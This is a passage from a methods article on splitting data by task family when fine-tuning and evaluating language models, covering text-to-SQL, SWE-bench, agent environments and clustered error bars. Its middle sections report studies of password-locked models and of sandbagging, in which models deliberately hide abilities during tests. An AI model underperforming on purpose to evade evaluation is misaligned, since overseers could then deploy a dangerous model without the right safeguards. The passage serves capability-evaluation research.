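| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46 | 51 | 32 |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 52 | 59 | 5 |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 57 | 71 | 20 |
| Academic | 1.1 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

On Advising, a set of students' questions about university courses, the template program beat the neural network on the question split. A system can therefore do well on that split without being able to compose new queries. On the query split, the network returned another of the dataset's queries with different names filled in for 675 of the 705 test questions.

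The result for Academic is different because the dataset has only 1.1 questions per query, so a random split is already close to a template split. The network's high scores on both splits probably come from the very regular questions, which all begin with "return me". On IMDB and Yelp, two other small datasets, the network did badly on both splits.

These systems had to learn SQL from the training set. A current language model has seen a great deal of SQL in pretraining, so its score should drop much less on unfamiliar patterns, and the size of these drops doesn't show what an evaluator would find today. The reason for the drops still applies, though. When a test shares its templates with the training set, a model can score higher by recognising a pattern it has practised.

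Finegan-Dollak and colleagues think a question split suits a dataset that covers everything users will want to ask, because the system then only has to handle different phrasings. But users also combine requests. A system that has learned to list a professor's courses, and to list the courses that meet on Fridays, should be able to list the courses that this professor teaches on Fridays.

Splitting by template also changes what the test measures. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) reports that the most common 13% of query templates account for 90% of queries, and that common templates tend to be simpler. If the evaluator holds out templates at random, about 87% of them will come from the rare group, which accounts for a tenth of real queries. Unless the evaluator weights the results by template frequency, the score may be well below the accuracy ordinary users would see.

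*TrustSQL* (2024) includes both familiar and unfamiliar query structures in the test sets of its single-subject datasets. Three-quarters of the structures in the test also appear in training. The paper labels the test items, so an evaluator can score a model separately on each group.

### Holding out repositories, environments and kinds of task

Software projects make convenient task families because each has its own code, conventions and contributors. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from 2,294 real problem reports in 12 Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, and must write a change that makes the project's tests pass. CodeLlama, which they wanted to test, mostly produced placeholders or unrelated code, so they collected 19,000 pairs of reports and fixes from 37 other projects and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of them, leaving out the longest.

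After this training, the 13-billion-parameter version solved 0.70% of the test problems, or about 16, when a search program chose which files it saw. This score is weak evidence about whether the split was too distant, because the test was hard for every model of the time. Claude 2, the best model in the original comparison, solved only about 2% without such training. The split also applies only to the fine-tuning data, and CodeLlama may well have seen code from the 12 test projects in pretraining, since they are popular and public.

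In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of distance more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one of five simulated environments, then tested it in all five: an online shop (WebShop), a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI).

| Training environment | Gain in that environment (points) | Average gain in the other four (points) |
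|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI | 21.8 | −3.2 |

The untrained model scored 28.6% in WebShop. It scored 86.5% after training in WebShop, and between 10.3% and 47.1% after training in one of the other environments. The lowest score came after training in BabyAI, so an evaluator who had chosen BabyAI for training would have rated the model's shopping ability well below what it showed with no training.

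A change in difficulty between training and test mattered much less than a change in environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the model only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.4% it reached after training on hard tasks. The model probably learned from the easy tasks how this particular shop works, such as which actions it accepts, and that was much of what it needed for the hard ones.

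*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper drop. Its 1.7-billion-parameter model reads a formal description of a small world and has to list actions that reach a goal. The researchers generated 40,000 examples from ten such worlds for training and validation, and removed duplicates so that no problem could be in both training and test. The fine-tuned model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same ten worlds and for none of 500 problems from two other worlds. Adding reinforcement learning, with a program that checks each plan, didn't help in the new worlds.

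Belcamino and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning couldn't start from the untrained model because it so rarely earned a reward. It therefore seems more likely that training taught the model to plan in ten particular worlds than that the model could already plan and training in the wrong worlds failed to bring this out. The result comes from a single run of a very small model, and larger models may transfer more.

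The best-known split of this kind holds out whole types of task. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model to follow written instructions and called the result FLAN. They counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included no dataset from any cluster it belonged to. This meant fine-tuning a separate model for each cluster they tested, and each run took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores.

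Training on the other clusters improved the two largest of the five model sizes on unseen kinds of task, but made the models with eight billion parameters or fewer worse at them. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 training tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity. A model can therefore do poorly on a distant split for reasons unrelated to whether it has the tested ability.

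### Splitting by date

In a split by date, the test tasks must be newer than both the fine-tuning data and the model's pretraining data. If they are newer than only the fine-tuning data, the pretraining data may already contain them. If they are newer than both, no exact copy can have leaked, provided the dates are right. This makes splitting by date attractive when nobody can search the pretraining data.

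Tasks with later dates can still resemble earlier ones. An exam question written last week may be a reworded old one, the manager of the hotel database will ask next month's questions in the same form as this month's, and software projects keep producing similar bugs. A split by date therefore supports a claim about future tasks from the same source, much as a random split supports a claim about further items from the same pool.

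Jimenez and colleagues compared models' scores on problems from before and after the start of 2023, giving the models the files that needed changing. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older problems and 4.23% of the newer ones, and ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.49% and 0.77%, respectively. GPT-4 fell from 1.96% to zero, but they tested it on only a quarter of the problems. They found the small differences for most models encouraging. But with scores this low, a moderate effect of leaked solutions would be hard to detect.

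*SWE-Bench+* (2024) collected problems that people reported after the models' training cut-offs. Success rates fell to between 0.55% and 3.83% for the three systems it tested. Leakage of the older problems could explain the fall, but the newer problems may also be harder. *SWE-Bench+* also found that, for one leading system, 32.67% of the successful fixes on the original test were for problems whose report or comments contained the solution. No split can remove this kind of leak, because the answer is in the test item.

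### Testing elicitation on a known ability

If a model scores low after training on distant tasks, it may lack the ability, or the training may have failed to bring it out. An evaluator can't easily tell which is true of an ordinary model, because nobody knows what it can do. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding an ability in a model themselves.

They trained each model on two kinds of example. When the prompt contained a password, the model learned to imitate a strong model's answers. When the password was missing or wrong, it learned to imitate a much weaker one. If x is a problem, the training set was

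{(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

The default password was an innocuous sentence telling the model that the problem was special and that it should read carefully. 80% of the weak examples included a different sentence as a wrong password, so that the model wouldn't learn to do well whenever the prompt contained an extra sentence.

The researchers can measure the hidden ability by giving the model the password and scoring its answers. They then fine-tune the locked model without using the password and see how much of that ability returns. Unlike evaluators of an ordinary model, they know how much ability there is to recover.

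The problems used to lock the model must also be separate from those used to unlock it. Otherwise, unlocking might only restore answers the model learned in training with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues used 10% of each task's problems to train the weak model, 40% for locking, 30% for unlocking and 20% to measure the result. For MATH's 12,500 problems, that is 1,250, 5,000, 3,750 and 2,500.

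To test whether training on one domain restores ability in others, they locked models across several domains and fine-tuned them on 512 good demonstrations from just one. For MATH, the domains were algebra, geometry and a group they called numbers. For MMLU, they were science, biology, law and business, and a miscellaneous group. They also locked models on both maths and programming and trained them on only one of the two. Training on one domain usually restored as much ability in the others as training on 512 demonstrations drawn from all of them. The recovery was essentially complete on MATH and more variable on MMLU. Training on one domain also worked when each domain had its own password, although those models were less thoroughly locked initially.

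In another experiment, the researchers trained on a domain they had left out of the locking. The main text says that this isn't very effective because the lock had spread to that domain anyway. An appendix says that such models needed about as many demonstrations as ordinary locked ones. The safest reading is that training on an apparently unlocked domain doesn't reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but the experiment is too limited to show that such training always fails.

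All these locks were probably easier to undo than a natural failure to show an ability. Each depended on a simple trigger, and the researchers had trained the strong behaviour into the model shortly before trying to recover it. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as much data.

### Both errors in one model

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used similar locks to study sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. One team prepared five models, and another tried to find out which were underperforming. Two were underperforming, Cedar on many kinds of task and Oak only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking challenges.

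A single demonstration from a test of difficult science questions raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 points. Demonstrations from other tasks had almost no effect on Oak's hacking score, although the password showed that the model could score 13 points higher. A single demonstration from the hacking challenges raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

For Oak, the distant training missed 13 points of hidden ability, and the close training overshot the password score by about 22 points. The overshoot may include new skill, but it could also be existing ability that the password didn't bring out. The training method also biases the scores upward, because the researchers kept the epoch that raised the evaluation score most.

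The difference between Cedar and Oak probably explains why distant training worked so well for Greenblatt and colleagues. If a single cause suppresses an ability in every domain, training in one domain can remove that cause in all of them. If a model holds back on only one kind of task, the evaluator has nothing to correct in the other domains.

Taylor and colleagues also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, and none of the models improved. They cite earlier studies in which this training had unlocked models, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues, and note that those studies often used training data much closer to the tests.

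Training on examples close to the test can also inflate test scores, even with a single example. After training on one winning game of noughts and crosses, most models won nearly every game. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. Splitting those games at random would not have helped, because all the test games were closely related.

### Which error costs more

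When an evaluation tests whether a model is dangerous, an overestimate may lead a developer to hold back a harmless model. Taylor and colleagues warn that an underestimate may lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model with too few safeguards, without users or outsiders understanding the risk.

Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, and F the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model is the cheaper choice on average when q·M is greater than (1 − q)·F, or

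q > F/(F + M)

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should restrict the model when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5%.

Missing a hidden ability would do much more harm than overestimating one, so an evaluator should worry about this more than about a few leaked items. That favours training on tasks close to the test. If the model still scores low after such training, the result is reassuring even if some items leaked, because leaks normally raise scores. A high score after training only on distant tasks is alarming, since the model reached it without practising that kind of task.

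This argument has limits. Close training can fail if the demonstrations are poor. Greenblatt and colleagues found that models trained on a weaker model's answers often stayed well below their true ability, however many answers they saw. Close training can also raise false alarms. In the sandbagging study, two models that were not sandbagging each gained 10 points on some test after training on a single example from it. If nearly every model looks dangerous after close training, developers will start to ignore the result.

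Overestimating a model's ability can do more harm than underestimating it, as when a hospital wants a model to query patient records or a developer relies on one to catch security flaws. In these cases, the score on unfamiliar task families should count for more.

### Reporting two scores

Evaluators can hold out data at more than one level. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues recommended reporting both of their splits, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) follows a similar plan. Its validation set contains new examples of the training tasks, while its test set contains only tasks absent from training. Comparing results on the two sets helps distinguish improvement on the training tasks from improvement that carries over to new ones.

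In the database example, one training run is enough for both scores. The evaluator holds out two of the ten databases, which contain 80 questions, and another 80 questions chosen at random from the other eight. The model trains on the remaining 240. These numbers are made up.

| Test questions | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar databases | 45 | 75 | 30 |
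| New databases | 40 | 55 | 15 |

The starting scores are necessary because the reserved databases may be harder. Here the difference in starting scores accounts for 5 of the 20 points between the final scores. The other 15 could come from the model learning the tables it trained on, which wouldn't help with new ones, or from ability that the training failed to bring out on unfamiliar databases. The evaluator can't tell which from the two final scores, but with only the first, they wouldn't know there was a gap to investigate.

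If the gains had been equal, familiarity with particular databases would be an unlikely explanation. But the same people wrote all the questions, so both gains could still be specific to this benchmark and not appear on a control benchmark.

A developer with two scores can also quote whichever is more convenient, so the evaluator should state before training which one will be decisive. For a test of dangerous abilities, that should usually be the higher score, unless there is specific evidence that leakage produced it.

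### Where does a family end?

A critic can object that evaluators invent the labels "family" and "domain", so a score on "unseen families" has no fixed meaning. The studies above support the first claim. Greenblatt and colleagues put econometrics in their miscellaneous group and formal logic with the sciences, and say only that they wanted balanced and relatively natural categories. Belcamino and colleagues call each of their small worlds a domain, but all of them are planning puzzles, so a wider definition would make them task families in a single domain.

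Even a formal rule requires a choice about what to mask. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues masked the names and numbers in a query but kept its tables and columns. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also masks the columns, so only its rule keeps the question about employees' pay on the same side of the split as the Lisbon question.

The effect of splitting by query can also depend on the notation. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues replaced SQL with logical formulas for two of the datasets, it made little difference whether they split by question or by query. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" share one SQL query but have two different formulas. The formulas stay closer to the wording of the question, so questions that the SQL split would have kept together could be divided between the training and test sets.

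The levels are still meaningful, because a boundary only has to match the claim being tested. Someone who wants to know whether a model can work with new databases should hold out databases, whether or not databases are a natural category. The evaluator has to state the rule used to split the data, because "unseen queries" could mean several things.

When leakage is the main worry, it is safer to keep borderline cases on the same side of the split. When Wei and colleagues tested natural language inference, they also removed their cluster of paraphrase tasks from training, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is too similar to deciding whether one follows from the other. However, this makes the training tasks less like the test tasks, so training may bring out less of the model's ability.

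A split can also test several distances from the training data. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of maths problems generated from templates, uses three kinds of test, ranging from extensions of patterns the model has practised, through new combinations of skills, to problems that need an unconventional approach. A model can pass the first kind and fail the third, so separate results are more informative than a single verdict on whether it generalises.

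An evaluator who is unsure where one template ends and another begins can split the data under two different masking rules and compare the results. If fine-tuning raises the score on held-out templates by 22 points under one rule and 21 under the other, the choice of rule makes no practical difference to this test. If the gains are 22 and 6, the evaluator should report both and look at the questions that moved from one side of the split to the other.

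## How is a split by family built, and how certain is the resulting number?

Once an evaluator has decided which similarities matter, a program can build the families. It links two items if they share a template, a source or a solution, or if their similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. A family, called a connected component in mathematics, consists of an item and every other item linked to it, directly or through other items. The program then assigns whole families to the training, validation and test sets, keeping the sets close to their intended sizes and similar in difficulty.

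### Twelve questions by hand

These twelve questions come from three of the ten databases in the running example. The last column gives the share of ten attempts that the model got right before fine-tuning. These figures are made up.

| No. | Question | Starting accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many hotels in Lisbon have more than 50 rooms? | 50 |
| 2 | How many hotels in Porto have more than 120 rooms? | 50 |
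| 3 | Count the places to stay in Lisbon whose room total exceeds fifty. | 40 |
| 4 | How many hotels in Lisbon have more than 50 employees? | 60 |
| 5 | Which hotel in Lisbon has the most rooms? | 70 |
| 6 | How many employees in Sales earn more than 40,000 euros? | 50 |
| 7 | How many employees in Marketing earn more than 55,000 euros? | 50 |
| 8 | What is the average salary in each department? | 30 |
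| 9 | Which airline had the most delayed flights in March? | 40 |
| 10 | Which airline had the most delayed flights in June? | 40 |
| 11 | List the direct flights from Oslo to Rome. | 70 |
| 12 | How long is the flight from Oslo to Rome? | 50 |

The evaluator links two questions if any of these rules applies:

- Their queries are identical after masking names and numbers. This links questions 1, 2 and 3 to one another, 6 to 7, and 9 to 10.
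- They have the same source. Questions 11 and 12 came from the same page of a manual.
- Their word overlap (Jaccard similarity) is at least 0.6. This links 1 to 2 (0.67), 1 to 4 (0.82), 6 to 7 (0.67) and 9 to 10 (0.80).

Questions 2 and 4 overlap by only 0.54, so they aren't linked directly, but both are linked to question 1 and therefore belong to the same family. This gives six families: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5}, {6, 7}, {8}, {9, 10} and {11, 12}.

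If the evaluator wants six questions for training, three for validation and three for the test, the family of four fits only in training, which then needs two more questions. These must be a pair, because using the two single questions would leave three pairs, which can't fill two sets of three without splitting a pair. Validation and test then each get a pair and a single question. The evaluator can choose whichever of the twelve possible assignments best balances difficulty. With {1, 2, 3, 4} and {6, 7} in training, {9, 10} and {5} in validation, and {11, 12} and {8} in the test, the average starting accuracy is 50% in every set. Swapping questions 5 and 8 would keep the sizes the same but raise the test set's starting accuracy to 63% and lower the validation set's to 37%.

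Real benchmarks have too many possible assignments to check them all. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues suggest making many random assignments and keeping the one whose groups differ least (*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, 2017). For the database questions, the program could compare the groups on starting accuracy, query length and the number of tables each query needs.

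### The chaining problem

A cautious evaluator may want to link more questions, for example by lowering the word-overlap threshold to 0.3 and linking all questions about the same database. Question 4 is then linked to question 6, because both contain "how many employees in … more than" (word overlap 0.43). Question 5 is linked to question 9, because both begin with "which" and ask for "the most" of something (word overlap 0.31). All twelve questions now form one family, so they cannot be split by family.

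It took both changes to cause this. The largest family has six questions with the lower threshold alone and five with the database links alone. With both, a chain that alternates between the two kinds of link can reach every question.

*A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (Zheng and Xu, 2026) found the same effect in real text. Zheng and Xu linked passages with nearly the same wording, then passages from the same document, then combined the two sets of links. In Doc2Dial, a collection of 31,602 passages from government-service documents, the largest family contained 1.3% of passages with wording links alone, 1.6% with document links alone, and 98.8% with the two combined. In MyFixit, a collection of repair guides, the largest family grew from under 0.2% with either kind of link to 41.6% with both. In the other four collections, the largest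 combined family held between 1.5% and 13.8% of passages.

It isn't enough to count the families, since there may be one huge family and many tiny ones. Zheng and Xu also calculate an effective number of families,

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … )

where each p is one family's share of all items. Six equal families would give 6, while the six families in the worked example give 4.8. The combined links in Doc2Dial left 18 families but an effective number of only 1.02. A large family isn't always fatal, because it can go into training. In MyFixit, that would leave 58% of the passages for the other sets, but in Doc2Dial only 1.2%.

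### Breaking up a giant family

The simplest remedy for a giant family is to raise the threshold. In the example with database links, a threshold of 0.4 separates the flight questions from the rest, and 0.6 separates all three databases. However, pairs with similarities just below the threshold can then end up on opposite sides of the split. Raising the threshold may not be enough, either. When Zheng and Xu loosened the wording rule for MyFixit from exact matches to a similarity of 0.5, the largest family linked by wording grew only from 0.17% to 0.70% of passages. Combining the wording links with the document links had a far larger effect, so an evaluator with a giant family should first reconsider which kinds of link to combine.

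The evaluator can also delete the items that connect otherwise separate groups. In *Lo-Hi* (2023), a drug discovery benchmark, 95% of the molecules belonged to one component. Its method removes as few molecules as possible to break that component into parts small enough to distribute between training and test.

Another remedy is to split the data between communities, which are groups with many links inside them and few between them. Some links will still cross from training to test, so *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) includes an optional last step that deletes every training item linked to a test item. The number of items deleted depends on which family is in the test. In the worked example, with a threshold of 0.3, testing on the four flight questions removes only question 5 from training. Testing on the five hotel questions removes questions 6, 7, 9 and 10, which are four of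 the seven training questions.

Lavertu and colleagues expect to lose few items this way, but the loss in their experiment seems substantial. They started with 11,059 peptides (short chains of amino acids). After filtering, the three sets together held about 8,870 on average, a fifth fewer. A loss of that proportion would be a serious problem for a benchmark of 400 questions.

They recommend setting the threshold so that test items are about as far from their nearest training item as typical inputs are in real use. For the hotel manager's database, this would mean collecting some of the questions staff ask and measuring how far each is from the nearest training question.

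### Minimising similarity across the split

Links are all or nothing, so a pair with a similarity of 0.59 counts the same as a pair with nothing in common if the threshold is 0.6. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, avoid choosing a threshold by adding up the similarities of all pairs that end up in different sets:

L = sum of sim(x, x′) over all pairs x, x′ in different sets

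Their software, DataSAIL, searches for the assignment that minimizes L while keeping each set close to its intended size. It can also keep the proportions of chosen classes similar across sets, so an evaluator could balance difficulty by defining easy, medium and hard questions as classes.

Joeres and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method finds the best answer to every large case in a reasonable time. DataSAIL therefore groups the items into a fixed number of clusters, then uses a standard optimisation program to assign the clusters to sets. On one dataset of molecules, about 50 clusters gave good splits, and using more than 150 brought no further improvement. DataSAIL doesn't discard any items when splitting a simple list.

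A test item can leak even when the total similarity L is low. Splitting 400 questions into halves separates 40,000 pairs. If their average similarity is 0.06, L is 2,400, and an exact copy of a test item in the training set adds only 1 to that. The clustering will usually keep such a pair together, but it seems safer to join all confirmed duplicates into families before optimising which half each family goes in. The evaluator can then check each test item's similarity to its nearest training item, which would reveal a copy.

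Joeres and colleagues warn that their splits give overly pessimistic scores if the model will later be used on data similar to its training data. The similarity measure also has to fit the claim, because a split that minimises overlap in wording can still put questions that need the same query in both the training and test sets.

### Evidence from biology

Biologists have the most experience with these methods, probably because evolution produces families of related molecules much as a template produces related questions. Lavertu and colleagues tested their method by predicting how strongly peptides inhibit bacteria. The correlation between a small neural network's predictions and the measurements was 0.66 with a random split and 0.51 with a split by family, with training sets of the same size. The choice of split can also change which model looks better. The network clearly beat a simpler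 linear model on the random split (0.66 against 0.60) but was slightly worse on the family split (0.51 against 0.52).

*Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* shows that the score also depends on which similarity the split removes. The study retrained four models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a given small molecule, and measured how well they ranked true pairs above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.93 to 0.96 on the original split and 0.88 to 0.91 when the test enzymes were unlike those in training, but only 0.55 to 0.56 when the test molecules were unlike those in training. An evaluator who had held out only enzymes would have thought that the models generalised well.

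These results show that a split by family can reveal a serious weakness. But as with the early text-to-SQL systems, the size of the drops is a poor guide to how much a language model's score would drop, because the model may already have learned the task in pretraining.

### Cross-validation for small benchmarks

If a benchmark has only ten databases and the evaluator holds out two for a single test, the result depends heavily on which two are picked, and the model never trains on them. Leave-one-family-out testing avoids this by holding out each database in turn. The evaluator fine-tunes the starting model on nine databases and tests it on the tenth, then starts again from the same model with another database held out. After ten runs, every question has a result from a model that didn't train on its database.

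Grouped cross-validation reduces the number of runs by holding out several families at a time. With two databases held out per run, five runs are enough. Roberts and colleagues recommend holding out one block per run where computing time allows, because this leaves the most data for training. In each run, the evaluator should also set aside some of the training families as a validation set for choosing settings.

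In one example, Roberts and colleagues used satellite tracking data to model where 43 female elk in Alberta spent their time. When they assigned positions to five groups at random, the model appeared to predict extremely well. Its performance was lower and varied more between groups when they kept all of each animal's positions in the same group. Keeping animals with overlapping home ranges together as well made no further difference, which suggested that individual animals were already independent enough.

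An evaluator can use the same check on families of questions. If the score falls when the evaluator holds out whole templates but falls no further when they hold out whole databases, templates were probably large enough families to split by. A further fall is harder to interpret, because holding out larger families also changes the training material, which may then bring out less of the model's ability.

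Roberts and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated landscapes, where they could measure a model's true error on fresh data. Random splits underestimated the error, and splits by region usually gave much closer estimates. In another simulation, with related species, dividing the data into only five blocks slightly overestimated the error. They therefore recommend blocks no larger than necessary.

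Cross-validation averages the scores of several fine-tuned models, each trained without part of the data. An evaluator who wants one final model can train it on all the data, but then has no unseen questions left to test it on. Roberts and colleagues consider it safe to assume that this model will do at least as well as the blocked scores suggest. In a dangerous-capability test, an attacker who trains on all the available tasks may therefore do somewhat better than the average.

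### How many items is 200 items?

A model tends to pass or fail the items in one family together. If it misunderstands how the hotel table stores cities, it will get both the Lisbon and the Porto questions wrong. The second failure adds little information, so the score is less certain than it would be with the same number of unrelated questions.

The correlation ρ measures how closely results within a family agree. At ρ = 0, a result on one item says nothing about the others in its family, and at ρ = 1, they all have the same result. If a test has n items in families of m items each, then

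effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The formula follows from the variance of the total score. If each item's result has variance σ², the total for n independent items has variance nσ². In families of m items, each item also has a covariance of ρσ² with each of its m − 1 relatives, which raises the total variance to nσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean score, which is the same as for n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent items.

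Suppose a test has 200 items in 20 families of 10, and the correlation within families is ρ = 0.3. Dividing 200 by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, shows that the test gives about as much information as 54 independent items. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is therefore √(0.25/54), or 6.8 percentage points. Ignoring the families would give √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points.

This difference could change a safety decision. Suppose a developer wants to rule out an accuracy of 60% and the model scores 50%. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the smaller standard error gives an upper limit of 57% and appears to rule out 60%. The larger standard error gives an upper limit of 63%, so 60% can't be ruled out.

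| Test design | Items | Effective items at ρ = 0.3 | Standard error near 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 families of 1 | 200 | 200 | 3.5 |
| 20 families of 10 | 200 | 54 | 6.8 |
| 20 families of 20 | 400 | 60 | 6.5 |
| 40 families of 10 | 400 | 108 | 4.8 |
| 2 families of 40 | 80 | 6 | 20 |

Doubling the number of families doubles the effective number of items, but doubling the number of items in each family barely increases it. With 20 families and ρ = 0.3, the effective number can't exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however many questions each family contains. An evaluator who generates thousands of items from a few templates therefore gets much less evidence than the same number of independent items would provide.

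The last row is the test suggested earlier for reporting two scores, which holds out two new databases. A correlation of 0.3 may be too high for a whole database, since its questions differ more than template siblings do. But even at ρ = 0.05, the standard error would be nearly 10 points. Holding out two databases can therefore suggest a problem with unfamiliar databases, but it can't measure the problem's size.

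### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators don't have to guess ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that estimates the effect from the results themselves. For each family, let D be the number of correct answers minus the number expected if the family had the test's average accuracy. Then

standard error = √(sum of D² over all families) / n

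Suppose a test has four families of five items, and the model gets 5, 4, 1 and 0 right. It averages 2.5 correct answers per family, or 50%, so the values of D are 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5. Their squares add up to 17, and the square root of 17 divided by the 20 items gives a clustered standard error of 0.206, or 20.6 points. Treating the items as independent gives 11.2 points. If the model had got two or three items right in every family, the D values would have been small and the clustered standard error would have been lower than the one that assumes independence.

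Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88. Putting the MGSM ratio into the formula for effective items gives ρ of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the worked example is realistic for close variants of one problem.

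*evalci* (2026) is a Python library that does this kind of analysis from a table of individual items. It makes established statistical methods easier to apply and adds no new ones.

The right standard error depends on the claim. Clustered standard errors treat the families in the test as a sample from a larger population, so they suit claims about new families. A hotel chain that cares only about its existing databases, and tests on questions sampled from all of them, doesn't need to allow for the choice of databases. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, a score of 87% on 125 unseen mysteries has an ordinary standard error of about 3 points. That is fair for further mysteries from the same generator, but not for detective puzzles in general, because all 125 mysteries belong to one family and the variation between families can't be estimated from only one.

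### Corrections for few families

Clustered standard errors are reliable when there are many families. Miller's three benchmarks have between 250 and 1,045 families, while an evaluator may have ten. With so few, the formula tends to underestimate the error, because it measures each family's deviation from an average calculated from those same families.

A common correction multiplies the standard error by √(G/(G − 1)), where G is the number of families, and replaces 1.96 with a larger number from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. This number is 2.09 for 20 families, 2.26 for 10, 3.18 for 4 and 12.7 for 2. In the example with four families, the standard error rises from 20.6 to 23.8 points, and the 95% interval widens from 40 to 76 points on either side of the score, so it includes every accuracy from 0% to 100%. These corrections are still approximate, especially if one family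 is much larger than the others.

A sign-flip test can help check whether a gain after fine-tuning is due to chance. If training made no difference, each family's change would be about as likely to be positive as negative. The evaluator computes the average change for every possible combination of signs and counts how often it is at least as far from zero as the observed average. With five families there are 32 combinations, so even if all five improve, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 6.25%. Getting below the usual 5% threshold requires at least six families.

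### Comparing the same items before and after training

The evaluator usually wants to know how much the score rose. Since the model answers the same questions before and after training, the evaluator should calculate the uncertainty of the gain from the change on each question. Miller recommends this paired comparison because some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and subtracting the scores cancels this shared variation.

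In the chemistry example, the model rose from 30% to 62% on 200 questions. Suppose 72 answers changed from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. The net gain is 64 questions, or 32 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different sets of questions gives a standard error of 4.7 points, while the paired calculation gives 3.9:

√((80/200 − 0.32²) / 200) = 0.039

This still treats the questions as independent. Fine-tuning often affects a whole family in the same way, for example by teaching the model how one database stores dates, so the standard error of the average change should also be clustered by family. If all families are the same size, the evaluator can average the change within each family and treat each average as one observation.

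Suppose leave-one-family-out testing on the ten databases, with 40 questions each, gives gains of 25, 5, 20, 10, 30, 0, 15, 20, 10 and 15 points. The average is 15. The standard deviation is 9.1, so the standard error is 9.1/√10, or 2.9 points. With 2.26 as the multiplier for ten families, the 95% interval runs from about 8.5 to 21.5 points. With only the first two databases, the average would also have been 15, but the interval would have extended 127 points in each direction.

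Even the interval for ten databases is probably a little too narrow. Any two of the ten fine-tuned models share eight of their nine training databases, so their errors aren't fully independent.

An evaluator can use the same calculations to decide how large a test should be. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. If the questions come in families of ten, and the differences between the models' scores have a correlation of 0.3 within families, the test needs 3.7 times as many questions, or nearly 3,600.

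Asking each question several times also reduces uncertainty, but only the part that comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, so it can't make up for having few families. In another of Miller's examples, two attempts per question reduce the variance by a third, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The evaluator should average the attempts at each question before calculating the error, because repeated attempts don't count as independent questions.

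### Variation between splits and training runs

The error formulas so far treat the fine-tuned model as fixed. But another run with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model, because the seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. A different split would change both the training data and the test set.

Lavertu and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten seeds. The neural network's correlation had a standard deviation of 0.019 with random splits and 0.036 with splits by family. Family splits probably vary more because moving one large family changes many items at once. Each seed changed both the split and the training run, so the experiment can't show how much of the variation came from training.

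To separate the two, an evaluator can train several times on one split and then repeat this on others. If S is the number of splits and R the number of runs on each, the variance of the average score is roughly

(variance between splits)/S + (variance between runs)/(S × R)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points between splits and 3 points between runs on the same split. The mean of fifteen runs on one split then has a standard error of 4.1 points. The standard error falls to 1.9 points with three runs on each of five splits, and to 1.3 points with one run on each of fifteen splits. An evaluator who can do only a few runs should therefore use a new split for most of them, with a couple of repeats to measure how much scores vary between runs on the same split.

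The evaluator should fix the splits in advance and report results for all of them. Averaging over many splits removes the effect of chance in any one split, but every split of this benchmark uses the same ten databases, so the uncertainty from having only ten remains.

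## How have elicitation studies divided tasks between training, tuning and final testing?

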